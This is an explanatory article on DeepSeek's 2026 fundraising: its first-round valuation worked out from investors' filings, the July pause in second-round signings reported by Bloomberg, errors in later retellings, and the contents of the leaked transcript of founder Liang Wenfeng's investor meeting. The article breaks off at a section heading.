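# DeepSeek's July 2026 fundraising pause and its effect on investors and the second round

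## DeepSeek, its first outside money and the second round

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It develops large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, and releases them as open source, so others can download and run them. Liang Wenfeng, its founder and chief executive, started it in July 2023 and accepted no outside investment until 2026. In June 2026 DeepSeek completed its first sale of shares to outsiders, raising about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), and in July it opened a second round. On 25 July Bloomberg reported that the company had told prospective investors it would not sign agreements they expected to sign within days. The round restarted by early August, and in early October Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan, and possibly almost 100 billion. Whether the pause cost anyone money depends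 on the price DeepSeek was asking for its shares beforehand, and the reports from July differ on that price.

### How Liang paid for DeepSeek, and why that stopped being enough

Liang's fortune began with High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which uses computer models to choose its trades. He founded it in 2015 with Xu Jin, a fellow alumnus of Zhejiang University, according to *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). High-Flyer introduced its first AI model in 2016. Its assets under management exceeded 10 billion yuan by 2019, briefly passed 100 billion in 2021 and were above 70 billion at the start of 2026. Its products returned 56.55% on average in 2025. Reuters describes DeepSeek as relying on High-Flyer for financing, while The Information, an American technology news site, describes it as relying entirely on Liang's personal wealth.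 The difference matters little because Liang indirectly owns about 76% of High-Flyer.

Before the first round, Liang owned 34% of DeepSeek directly and a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en owned the other 66%, according to *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人* (叶, 2026), an article in China's National Business Daily.

DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, when its cheap V3 and R1 models made Chinese companies look much closer to the American leaders than many people had assumed. Staying close proved expensive, and Reuters reported in May 2026 that the company had dropped its objection to outside capital because it wanted more computing capacity and better benefits for its employees. *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026), from the newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), reported that DeepSeek was also building a data centre in Inner Mongolia and developing its own chip for inference (running a trained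 model). In late June DeepSeek advertised 33 kinds of job and said it wanted to at least double the size of every department.

In a 26 June headline, The Information attributed the fundraising to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that had "spooked" DeepSeek. That is consistent with the other explanations, since a company may decide it needs more computers and engineers after a rival advances.

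DeepSeek's revenue could not have covered its costs. The Information later reported revenue of about 475 million yuan for the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times the figure for all of 2025 but less than a hundredth of what the first round raised. All nine of the products High-Flyer displays lost more than 20% in July, but those losses cannot explain the original decision to accept outside money, which DeepSeek had made three months earlier.

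### How a private funding round runs

A private company sells new shares by negotiating with investors it chooses. They first discuss the company's business and a price for the shares. The company then decides each investor's allocation, the amount it will let that investor put in. Both sides are bound once they sign the investment agreement. At closing, which comes later, the investors pay and the company issues their shares. An investor who has an allocation but no signed agreement therefore usually has little more than an expectation of being able to invest.

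DeepSeek invited only a small number of institutions to its talks. One Chinese investor who took part told the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) that DeepSeek's abilities were among the best in the world. The investor said they still turned the deal down because DeepSeek had disclosed too little about how it would make money and how investors would eventually cash out (*DeepSeek真实估值浮出水面？*, 2026).

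The luggage maker Anhui Korrun bought a small part of the first round through a fund, and because Korrun is listed, its filings give dates for the later stages. In 开润股份's *关于全资子公司与专业投资机构共同投资的公告* (2026), a filing of 1 June, Korrun disclosed that a subsidiary had signed a partnership agreement on 29 May and promised 40 million yuan to a fund managed by the venture capital firm Monolith. The manager could call for the money at three working days' notice. If the fund failed to make its investment, the manager would return any unused money, after costs. The partners had all paid by 17 June, and the investment was complete on 15 July, according to Reuters, 47 days after the agreement was signed.

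The 29 May agreement tied Korrun to the fund, not to DeepSeek, and the filing describes the fund's target only as AI-related companies. The agreement still shows how large the gap between signing and completing an investment can be. The fund's growth also gives some indication of demand. It had commitments of 680 million yuan when Korrun signed and had collected 2.9 billion yuan less than three weeks later.

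The price in such a round is based on the pre-money valuation, which is the value the parties put on the company before the new money goes in. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new money. An investor's stake is the amount they invest divided by the post-money valuation.

Suppose a bakery has 8 million shares, and its owners agree with an investor that the business is worth 80 million yuan before any investment. Each share then costs 10 yuan. The investor puts in 20 million yuan and receives 2 million new shares. The post-money valuation is 100 million yuan, and the investor owns 20%. If the 80 million were instead the post-money valuation, the business would be worth 60 million before the investment, each share would cost 7.50 yuan, and the same 20 million would buy 25%. A news report that gives "a valuation of 80 million" without specifying which kind could describe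 either deal.

### The first round

DeepSeek opened the first round in April 2026 at a valuation of around $10 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Prepares for $71 Billion IPO Amid Rising Valuation* (2026). The valuation had risen about fivefold by the time the round closed in mid-June. *或超3250亿元！上市公司公告意外“曝光”DeepSeek估值* (2026), an article on the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), compiled the following contributions reported by Chinese media.

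| Investor | Reported sum (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent (internet and games) | 10 |
| CATL (batteries), with an affiliated fund | 5 |
| NetEase (internet and games) | 3 |
| JD.com (online retail) | 3 |
| Monolith (venture capital) | 3 |
| IDG Capital (venture capital) | 3 |
| Loyal Valley Capital (investment firm) | 1.5 |
| Shixiang (venture capital) | 1.5 |
| China's national AI industry fund | 0.98 |

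These add up to just under 51 billion yuan, the total that several Chinese reports give. DeepSeek's founder was thus the largest investor in its first round to include outside money. Jiang (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the 20 billion was Liang's own money and that leading the round would keep him in charge of the company's direction. The outside investors mostly accepted limited rights.

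On 14 July DeepSeek registered a capital increase from 15 million to about 16.45 million yuan. Registered capital is a nominal amount that Chinese companies use to record who owns what, and is unrelated to market value. The new shareholders were Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership that pools the money of Tencent, CATL and the other private investors, with 8.52%, and the national AI fund, with 0.28%. Liang's direct holding fell to 31.01% and Ningbo Cheng'en's to 60.19%.

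The outsiders contributed about 31 billion yuan, which buys about 8.8% of the company at the valuation implied by Korrun's filing. The two new shareholders together received that 8.8%, which leaves no new shares for Liang's 20 billion. Liang's direct holding also shrank in exactly the same proportion as Ningbo Cheng'en's. Perhaps Liang paid in the money without taking shares for it, or took them in some step outside the July registration. The public record does not show what happened.

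### What the first round valued DeepSeek at

DeepSeek has never published the round's valuation. The best evidence comes from filings by listed companies that invested through funds. Korrun disclosed that Monolith's fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265%. Dividing the payment by the stake gives a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, or about $52 billion. This is a post-money valuation because the stake is a share of the company after the investment.

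Some Chinese reports give a range of 325 to 351 billion yuan for DeepSeek's valuation, but the lower figure probably results from rounding. By-Health, a maker of food supplements, reported paying 130 million yuan for 0.04% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of 325 billion. It invested through the same fund as Korrun, and its portion of the fund's holding comes to 0.037% of DeepSeek, which implies about 351 billion.

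Jiuan Medical invested through a different fund, so its disclosure is a better check on the valuation. It paid 750 million yuan for about 0.21% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of roughly 357 billion yuan. Reuters called this "broadly consistent" with Korrun's figure. The national AI fund reportedly paid 980 million yuan for 0.28%, which implies 350 billion yuan.

Reuters cautioned that the filings do not specify whether the funds bought new shares, existing shares or securities with special rights, so the 350.88 billion valuation implied by this transaction may not be the round's official valuation. In the July registration, the two newcomers' combined 8.8% matches the increase in capital, so their shares must be new. Those shares may not carry the same rights as Liang's, and shares with weaker rights would normally be worth somewhat less.

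The competing figure is about 400 billion yuan. Jiang reported it in June, explicitly as a post-investment value, citing one person with knowledge of the deal, and 虎嗅网 was still giving "nearly 400 billion" in August. 叶 concluded that the filings contradict it. At 400 billion, the fund's 2.9 billion would have bought 0.725% of DeepSeek rather than 0.8265%, a difference too large to be due to rounding. The two valuations differ by about 50 billion yuan, the size of the round itself, so somebody may have mistaken 350 billion for the pre-money valuation and added the new money a second time, though this is a guess. The better baseline is 350.88 billion, because it rests on disclosures that listed companies are accountable for, while the 400 billion figure rests on anonymous accounts.

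### The opening terms of the second round

News of the second round broke on 14 July, the day DeepSeek registered the capital from the first. The company moved quickly partly because of unmet demand. Investors had offered more than 100 billion yuan in the first round, according to a participant interviewed by the magazine Caijing and cited by 虎嗅网, and DeepSeek had taken about half. *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who said the company came back so soon because it had limited the first round to a few backers and others still wanted to invest. DeepSeek was also preparing for a stock market listing.

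On the terms, three news organisations had three different accounts.

Bloomberg reported, according to China Money Network, that DeepSeek sought at least 10 billion yuan, and possibly much more depending on investor interest, at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan ($71 billion).

The Information reported a round of 50 billion yuan, citing three people with knowledge of the matter.

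Reuters' *DeepSeek reportedly to raise fresh capital at $74 billion valuation* (2026) cites two people for the valuation of about 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) and puts the size of the round at up to 50 billion yuan. Reuters repeated these terms on 16 July without saying whether the 500 billion was pre-money or post-money.

Bloomberg's 10 billion yuan was a minimum and the other two reports' "up to 50 billion" was a maximum, so both could be true of the same negotiation, and merging the accounts into "50 billion yuan at about 500 billion" would hide that difference. The outcome looks very different depending on which figure is used, since a final total of 100 billion yuan would be ten times the minimum but only twice the maximum. By October the description of the starting point had changed. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026),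 again working from a Bloomberg report, gave the original target as around 50 billion yuan.

If the number of shares stayed the same between the rounds, dividing the second round's pre-money valuation by the first round's post-money valuation gives the factor by which the share price rose. The result depends on which pair of figures one picks.

| Second-round valuation (yuan) | Rise over 350.88 billion | Rise over 400 billion |
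|---|---|---|
| 480 billion, pre-money | 37% | 20% |
| 500 billion, if pre-money | 42% | 25% |
| 500 billion, if post-money with 50 billion of new money | 28% | 12.5% |

A first-round investor could therefore have had a paper gain of an eighth to more than two-fifths within about a month. None of the prices was final. Jiang's article put the pre-money valuation at around $70 billion, but one of its sources warned that the talks were preliminary and the figure could change.

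## What Bloomberg reported on 25 July and what kind of pause it was

Fan and Li (2026) first reported the pause in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, eleven days after the second round became public. Other outlets retold this one article over the weekend, and several misreported parts of it.

### What DeepSeek told investors

DeepSeek told some prospective investors about the pause verbally, so there was no letter or email for other reporters to obtain. Investors may also have come away with different ideas of how long they would have to wait.

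DeepSeek paused the signing of investment agreements. The investors in Fan and Li's account had not yet signed, so DeepSeek did not break a signed deal with them. They may have signed a preliminary document such as a term sheet, which summarizes the main terms of a deal. A term sheet often obliges the parties to keep the talks confidential, but it does not usually oblige them to complete the investment. In the first round, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Close to Sealing $7 Billion Funding in Historic AI Deal* (2026), a group of investors led by Tencent and CATL began signing term sheets in the first week of June, and the round closed around the middle of the month. Nobody has reported whether the second round had reached the term sheet stage by late July.

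The investors expected to sign within days, but Fan and Li did not report that DeepSeek had promised them a date. The expectation was reasonable, given how quickly the first round had gone from term sheets to closing.

The sources said that DeepSeek might resume the deal later, but gave no date or condition. Fan and Li added, without attributing it to the sources, that negotiations remained fluid and that it was unclear whether DeepSeek had told all the prospective investors about the pause. The sources said the suspension stemmed "in part" from Liang's frustration over online reports about remarks he had made to investors during the first round, but did not say what else contributed to it.

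### How good the evidence was that weekend

All of this came from "people familiar with the matter", who asked for anonymity because the talks were private. Fan and Li did not say how many there were, or whether they worked for DeepSeek, investors or advisers. The evidence that signing had stopped was fairly good from the start, but the evidence for the reason was weaker, even if the same people supplied both. An investor who had just been told there would be no signing that week could report that reliably, but would know much less about what Liang was thinking and might not know what DeepSeek had told anyone else.

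Reuters wrote in its two-sentence story, *DeepSeek tells prospective investors of funding pause, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), that it could not immediately verify the report. In a fuller version, it added that it could not reach DeepSeek outside business hours. It was after eleven on a Saturday night in Hangzhou, so the company's failure to answer meant very little. But DeepSeek had also not replied to Caijing when the magazine published an article about the round on Wednesday 5 August.

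The closest thing to a denial was a South Korean report on 26 July. In *딥시크, 창업자 발언 유출에 2차 펀딩 중단*, 한 (2026) reported that DeepSeek had made no official statement but that an insider had called the information unreliable. The insider could have meant the pause or the transcript of Liang's remarks, whose authenticity Bloomberg had not verified. If the insider meant the pause, investors contradicted that claim ten days later.

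### The day of publication

Reuters dated the Bloomberg report to Saturday, 25 July, as did PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Reportedly Suspends Funding Round Ahead of IPO* (2026), which links to a Bloomberg page with that date in its address. The Next Web's *DeepSeek pauses its second fundraising round after founder’s leaked investor comments* wrongly dates it to Friday, 24 July. Time zones do not explain the mistake, because the crypto news service PANews had a Chinese summary online at 23:22 Beijing time on Saturday, when it was late morning the same day in New York (PANews, *DeepSeek据称告知投资者暂停第二轮融资*, 2026). Some Chinese accounts give 26 July, probably because most Chinese readers first saw the news on Sunday.

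Noqta's *DeepSeek Pauses $71 Billion Funding Round After Founder's Investor Remarks Leak* (2026) dates DeepSeek's conversations with the investors to 25 July, but Fan and Li gave no date for them, and Noqta seems to have used the date of the report. The Chinese financial portal 中财网 dates the transcript's appearance to 23 July (中财网, *梁文锋不满投资人泄露内部文件，DeepSeek新一轮融资或暂停*, 2026). If the publicity contributed to the decision to pause, DeepSeek told the investors between then and late on 25 July.

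### What went wrong in the retellings

The Next Web also wrote that Liang verbally told the backers to hold off. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek informed them, and mentioned Liang only to say that his frustration was part of the reason for the pause. He may have made some of the calls himself, but nobody has reported that he did.

Bloomberg's sources said that DeepSeek had told *some* would-be backers about the pause. Many retellings dropped the word "some", which was a smaller change but a more misleading one. *DeepSeek reportedly pauses second funding round amid market and geopolitical scrutiny* (Hsiao, 2026) refers simply to prospective investors, as does PANews, while PYMNTS kept the word. The omission is understandable, because "some" is also missing from the first sentence of Fan and Li's article and appears only in the second.

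Noqta also dropped the qualifier "in part", calling the leak "the reported cause". 中财网 went further, saying that investors had leaked the document and that Liang had ordered his team to review how it disclosed information and dealt with investors. Fan and Li did not report any such review or say who was behind the leak.

The retellings also disagree about whether DeepSeek was still preparing for a stock market listing. 中财网 reported that the preparations had stopped along with the round. Benzinga's *DeepSeek’s $71 Billion Boom Collides With an Awkward Nvidia Question* (2026) describes them as reportedly continuing. Fan and Li wrote only that DeepSeek had begun to prepare and might file as soon as 2026, which supports neither version. Benzinga also described the company as already valued at 480 billion yuan or more, but that was the minimum DeepSeek was asking for, and no investor had yet signed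 at that price.

The worst version is in a database of AI incidents kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. According to the OECD's *DeepSeek Faces Regulatory Scrutiny After AI Chip Acquisition Leak* (2026), a summary labelled "AI generated", DeepSeek halted the round after Liang's remarks revealed that it had acquired American chips illegally, and the disclosure set off regulatory scrutiny in both China and the United States. This would lead readers to think that the authorities had a hand in stopping the round, but Bloomberg reported no illegal purchase and no action by any regulator.

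### What Caijing's investors confirmed

The first substantial reporting from outside Bloomberg came on 5 August, in Caijing's *DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元* (邹, 2026). The article cited several investors who said that the second round had opened by mid-July at the latest and had suddenly stopped at the end of the month. Some investors on the waiting list for the talks had heard at the time that the plan to sign was on hold.

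This confirms the core of the July report, that the round stopped and that the stop concerned signing. It does not confirm the reason, because 邹 only repeated what other media had reported about it, again giving Liang's displeasure as one reason among others. The investors in Caijing's report also did not say whether DeepSeek had told everyone.

Caijing's confirmation may not be fully independent, because Bloomberg's story had been public for eleven days and some of Caijing's investors may also have been Bloomberg's sources. But they mentioned a waiting list, which Bloomberg had not, and this suggests that they were not just repeating the news. According to people involved in the deal, the investors in the talks included institutions that had missed out on the first round and first-round shareholders considering putting in more. The "some" in Bloomberg's report may therefore have included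 investors who never had priority.

### A pause and the things that resemble it

Bloomberg's sources called the event a suspension. An investor who has just had the phone call could mistake several other events for one. Suppose the bakery's owners plan to sign with their investor on Friday. If they call on Wednesday to say they won't sign this week but may come back to the deal later, that is a suspension, or pause. If they have decided not to sell any shares, it is a cancellation, and they will have to start again if they want money next year. If they raise the price of a share from 10 yuan to 12, it is a repricing. If they put this investor off and sign with somebody else on Friday, it is a rejection. If the lawyer is still working on the contract and everyone signs on Tuesday instead, it is an ordinary delay.

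Strictly defined, a pause is a deliberate decision to stop signing with all investors in a round without changing the price or abandoning the round. On 25 July there was evidence that DeepSeek's decision was deliberate and that it had not abandoned the round, but much less evidence about the price or whether the decision covered all investors.

An ordinary delay was the easiest alternative to rule out. Signing dates in private deals often move by a few days while lawyers finish the documents, but a company doesn't need to announce a suspension when that happens, and the sources gave a reason unrelated to paperwork. The pause could have been an ordinary delay only if the sources had misunderstood what DeepSeek told them.

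Cancellation was harder to exclude. DeepSeek had suspended the deal only "for now", but a company having second thoughts would probably say the same to keep investors available. It could also afford to walk away so soon after the first round, and Noqta argued that the planned listing made a second private round less urgent. But Fan and Li wrote that DeepSeek wanted the new money for an expensive expansion, including more computing capacity. A restart looked more likely than a cancellation, though nobody outside the company could have been sure until the round reopened in early August.

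Nobody reported a dispute over price or a new asking price in July. That is only weak evidence against a repricing, because a company planning to return with a higher figure would have had no reason to mention it yet, and unmet demand from the first round put DeepSeek in a good position to ask for more. Stronger evidence came later, when 邹 gave a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion yuan for the restarted round. That matches the figure Reuters had reported before the pause, if Reuters meant pre-money, and is 4% above Bloomberg's minimum of 480 billion. DeepSeek may have raised the price slightly, but there is no sign that it paused the round to do so.

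The remaining possibility is rejection, which the omission of the word "some" obscured more than the others. If DeepSeek had told only some investors that they would not be signing, it could in principle have signed with the rest without the rejected investors knowing. Bloomberg's sources said the whole deal was on hold, but they may have been the rejected investors. The information available in July was not enough to rule this out. Investors who spoke to Caijing made it much less likely by describing a halt to the round itself, and nobody has reported that any investor signed during the pause.

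Some institutions that had actively pursued DeepSeek told 邹 that, as of 5 August, they had not heard about the restart and, as far as they knew, everything was still on hold.

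## What the leaked transcript of Liang's investor meeting said

The remarks behind Liang's reported frustration came from an online investor meeting on 20 May 2026, while DeepSeek was still raising the first round. The meeting lasted 3 hours and 44 minutes. Liang spoke for about two and a half hours and then took questions for about an hour, according to *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) in the National Business Daily.

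### From a private call to a 42-page file

People in the industry knew about the meeting long before the transcript appeared. *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026), published on 18 June by the Chinese publication Elsewhere (别处发生), described a "four-hour meeting" that was already the subject of stories. Liang's remarks circulated in pieces over the following month. Elsewhere collected 52 of them from several sources and published them at 23:33 on 22 July in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026).

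The full transcript came out at almost the same time. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), published at midday on 23 July by the technology desk of the Chinese portal ifeng, reported that the file had circulated in the industry the night before. On the evening of 23 July, 李 and 温 wrote that it had been circulating widely online for about two days. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) and 中财网 both date the leak to 23 July, but ifeng's report shows that it happened by the evening of the 22nd. The earlier date leaves at least one more evening in which the publicity could have influenced DeepSeek's decision to stop signing.

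*这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026) gives the fullest description of the file, a 42-page PDF whose title presents it as the text of a recording of Liang's investor meeting. According to a note in the PDF, speech recognition software transcribed an audio file called "deepseek 0520.m4a" and an AI system tidied up the result. The note dates this work to 16 July, two days after news of the second round broke. Also according to the note, the software did not separate the speakers and may have got some names and numbers wrong. 姚 searched for the audio online and did not find it.

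No report has identified who leaked the transcript. Whoever made it had the recording, but a participant could have shared that recording with anyone in the eight weeks after the meeting. ChinaTalk's August analysis, *The DeepSeek Thesis*, asks who in the audience had reasons to "poke holes in Liang's vision", which assumes the leaker wanted to hurt him. The timing of the leak, 16 July, is consistent with an attempt to disrupt the second round, but also with someone remembering an old recording when DeepSeek was back in the news.

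The participants knew the meeting was private. In the copy of the transcript on the financial site Gelonghui, the host interrupts before the questions to say that Liang has shared some sensitive information. The host asks the investors not to record their screens or pass on any figures, particularly the number of chips.

### How far to trust the transcript

DeepSeek has neither confirmed nor denied that the transcript is genuine. It did not answer questions from 李 and 温 on 23 July or from Bloomberg on 25 July. On 26 July, Feng (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that the company had not officially confirmed the transcript. On 22 October, EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) still relied on Feng's statement.

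The best evidence for the transcript is that an unnamed institutional investor in DeepSeek told 李 and 温 that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. However, people who listened to a four-hour call two months earlier can vouch for the gist better than for every number. Fan and Li wrote that Bloomberg had not verified the posts, but their own sources took it for granted that Liang had made remarks to investors and that these were now online. The only evidence against the transcript is an insider's denial in 한's report, which may have been about the pause instead.

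Many readers believed the transcript because it sounded like Liang. 姚 pointed out that this is weak evidence. Liang gave two long interviews in 2023 and 2024, so his well-known voice is easy to imitate. But the transcript also includes a dropped video connection, a five-minute break and a complaint typed on the screen about DeepSeek's profits, details that would be odd for a forger to invent.

The transcript's wording is less reliable than its gist. In Gelonghui's copy, Liang tells investors that DeepSeek could not afford to "call" the largest models even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. 李 and 温 print "train", which makes much more sense. Gelonghui's copy also has speaker names that the PDF lacked, and asterisks where 李 and 温 name Zhipu, a rival company. Quotations from the transcript may therefore come from a text that several people have edited.

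Some of the errors change the meaning. In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), an English translation of selected questions and answers, an investor asks about a coding agent that would catch up to "the MILES/office level". Liang replies that the "office" target is fairly certain but the other is not. Momentum Works describes MILES as a DeepSeek training framework, but it's hard to see why DeepSeek would need to catch up with its own software. The transcription software may have misheard Mythos and Opus, two Anthropic models with similar-sounding names, in which case the exchange would make sense.

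### The gap with the United States

Chinese media, including Yicai, reported that Liang had said China continued to lag in AI. According to 凤凰网科技's summary, the lag is 12 to 18 months, and DeepSeek is trying to catch up with a twentieth of the computing power.

Liang blamed the lag almost entirely on computing power. Chinese companies could not buy enough chips and had less capital to spend on them. He saw almost no difference in talent, because the leading engineers in both countries largely came from the same group of people, some of whom had gone abroad while others stayed in China. He said American engineers had more experience only because they had been able to run more experiments.

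To illustrate the problem, Liang estimated that the world's largest model activated about 800 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese models activated only tens of billions. Activated parameters are the internal numbers a model uses to produce each piece of text, and a model with more of them needs more computing power. He said DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to train a model the size of the world's largest, not counting the research beforehand, and that there was basically no solution for now.

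The Chinese authorities might dislike this because, as The Next Web noted, Beijing had been promoting the idea that Chinese AI firms were rapidly catching up with American ones. Liang, the founder of the most famous Chinese AI firm, was explaining why they could not. But he was more optimistic than the headlines suggested. In Elsewhere's collection, he hopes to cut the lag to six months and then to three. He also told investors that Chinese AI would be cheaper than American AI, like other Chinese goods.

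American officials could have drawn opposite lessons from the meeting about their limits on chip exports. If a shortage of chips is all that holds China back, the limits are working. But Liang also thought Nvidia was "digging its own grave". He said that Chinese chips would have struggled to replace Nvidia's in a normal market, and that companies were now making them work because they had no choice.

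### How much DeepSeek relied on Nvidia

In May DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, according to Gelonghui's copy. Most of it had arrived in the previous month or two. Liang expected large deliveries over the next few months and said these would be "basically all Nvidia".

Liang wanted to spend as much of the new money as possible on chips, even at somewhat inflated prices. He said that spending it all within six months would be ideal, but he did not think this was possible. He thought the purchasing department would have done extremely well if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026, which was less than half of what the first round raised. DeepSeek was therefore limited by the supply of chips rather than by cash, and a few weeks' delay to the second round was unlikely to hold up its purchases.

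The remarks raised the question of where the chips had come from. The newsletter China AI Dispatch, citing Reuters, reported that on 14 May the United States had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies, and described the chip as far more powerful than any previously approved for China. DeepSeek must have received most of its computing power before any H200s sold under that clearance could have reached it. That computing power could have come from a larger number of weaker chips, which the United States allowed, so the figure of 20,000 does not show that DeepSeek broke any rules.

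A remark about "noncompliant" chips was more damaging. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told the investors that big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". In ChinaTalk's account, he did not say which rules he meant. They may have been American export controls or Chinese restrictions. On 15 May, five days before the meeting, China had banned the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules, so a company could get in trouble in China for buying a chip that Nvidia could legally sell.

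The claim in the OECD's AI-generated summary that DeepSeek had bought American chips illegally probably comes from this remark. The remark does not prove that, and the word may be a transcription error or a loose choice by Liang. But it was the remark most likely to interest American investigators. It would also matter to anyone who bought DeepSeek's shares after a listing, since a company that depends on chips it is not supposed to have could lose its supply or face penalties.

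### What Liang told investors about Huawei

Huawei had set aside about 16,000 chips for DeepSeek. Liang said the big internet companies were getting perhaps more than 100,000, and that this was probably all Huawei could make. He described the hardware gap as "four times plus two years", meaning that it took four of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to match one GB300 and that Huawei's product arrived about two years after Nvidia's comparable one.

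Outside estimates suggest that Liang, if anything, overrated Huawei's chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, tested the four-to-one figure against the chips' specifications and published results. The figure was roughly right for inference, where a GB300 did the work of about three Ascend 950s, but Cunningham estimated that a GB300 did the work of eight to ten when training the largest models. At that rate, DeepSeek would need 400,000 to 500,000 Huawei chips to train the 800-billion model, rather than 200,000. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and Huawei's total output of computing power this year to be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

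Cunningham calculated that the 16,000 chips could still plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's current customer traffic and much of its post-training, which refines a model after the main training run.

The transcript was probably embarrassing for Huawei because it suggested, in ChinaTalk's reading, that DeepSeek bought from the company mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. Liang had also disclosed roughly how Huawei was dividing its output among its customers. But he praised the product too. He said the Ascend 950 systems could do every task that the GB300 could, and that within a year people would see that the software for Chinese chips was no longer a problem. He was happy to pay twice Nvidia's price for the same performance.

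### Research before revenue

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly everything a person can, and that its products were a by-product. He thought the moment when DeepSeek would turn fully to making money was "very distant". He also thought that anyone who had come to him with a commercial plan in the past three years would have been wasting time, because the technology changed too quickly.

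Liang said DeepSeek prices its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, to recover the cost of new equipment in ten months. He called this a sixfold profit, presumably because equipment that lasts five years would pay for itself six times. He admitted that DeepSeek could make more money by charging more. Customers would use the service about as much at twice the price, which would nearly double revenue. When he once cut the price of a model to a quarter of what it had been, employees cheered in the company's group chat.

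The investors at the meeting could decide whether to accept this, and those who joined the first round did so knowingly. Public shareholders are often less patient, and one investor asked how Liang would balance AGI research against their interests. "We want it all", he answered, in Momentum Works' translation. He said a few hundred million dollars of revenue from business customers in 2026 would give DeepSeek a commercial base, and in the worst case it could stop doing research and live on its API revenue. The Information's later figure for the first seven months comes to only about $70 million, so he was either counting on very fast growth or expressing a hope.

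Liang said the one thing he would not give up was a stable team. He called losing key employees the company's biggest risk and said the first round had reduced it considerably because employees had received valuable share options.

Liang also told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". He was explaining why DeepSeek could not behave like Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, which in his view did not have to make money. ChinaTalk interprets the remark as a promise to be careful with investors' money. Taken literally, the remark soon became wrong, because China's national AI fund joined the first round.

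### Who reacted

The public reaction in China was largely favourable. Feng reported that the transcript went viral on Chinese social media, where Liang's talk of "restraint" appealed to people who value modesty and long-term ambition. Liang used the word for choices ranging from keeping prices low to leaving some markets to other companies. Both Elsewhere and 凤凰网科技 compiled lists of his quotations.

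Analysts outside China focused on chips. Trivium China took the transcript as evidence that the best Chinese labs trailed American ones because they lacked computing power, and Cunningham used it to estimate how close China was to training leading models without Nvidia.

None of this coverage includes a response from the Chinese government, Huawei, Nvidia or American export-control officials. Officials may well have complained to DeepSeek in private, but so far the only evidence for this is how awkward the remarks look. Bloomberg's account of what had gone viral did not mention the most awkward of them, about noncompliant chips.

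## How far Liang's frustration explains the pause

Liang's frustration probably set off the pause, but there is little evidence that it would have been enough on its own. There is reasonable evidence that online reports of his remarks frustrated him, and very good evidence that he could stop the round by himself. The claim that he stopped it because of his frustration comes from a single Bloomberg article, whose sources said only that the suspension stemmed "in part" from the frustration.

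### Liang's frustration

Only Fan and Li's anonymous sources have described how Liang felt, and neither he nor DeepSeek has commented. If the sources were investors, they probably heard about his feelings from DeepSeek's staff. A company that postpones a signing has to give investors a reason, and a founder's annoyance about a leak is a convenient one because they can't dispute it, though Liang may really have been annoyed.

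Liang's avoidance of publicity makes this explanation believable. He has given no interviews since early 2025 and hardly ever appears in public, according to China Newsweek's *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* (2026). For a long time, the only contact on DeepSeek's website was one email address. The transcript put about 34,000 Chinese characters of his private conversation online at once, by 李 and 温's count.

The friendly public reaction is some evidence against frustration as the explanation. After reading the transcript, a writer for the technology site 快科技 joked about wanting to call the founder "Saint Liang" and bet that DeepSeek would not raise its prices (*看完梁文锋的闭门会 我敢打赌DeepSeek不会涨价了*, 2026). But praise may not have eased Liang's frustration, since he had not wanted to be quoted at all.

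### Liang's power to stop the round

Liang kept voting control of DeepSeek after the first round, and Jiang and Chen wrote in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* that he would still steer the company. The investors whose signing DeepSeek postponed had no enforceable agreement.

Liang was also under little financial pressure to keep raising money. On 23 July, Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek "doesn't really need external funds". The first round had just brought in more money than Liang expected DeepSeek to be able to spend on chips in 2026. Because a short pause would do DeepSeek so little harm, mild annoyance might have been enough to cause one, so the pause is not evidence that Liang was furious.

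Fan and Li did not report who decided to pause the round. It's hard to imagine anyone at DeepSeek suspending a round this large without Liang's consent, but a lawyer or a finance manager could have suggested the pause.

### From frustration to a pause

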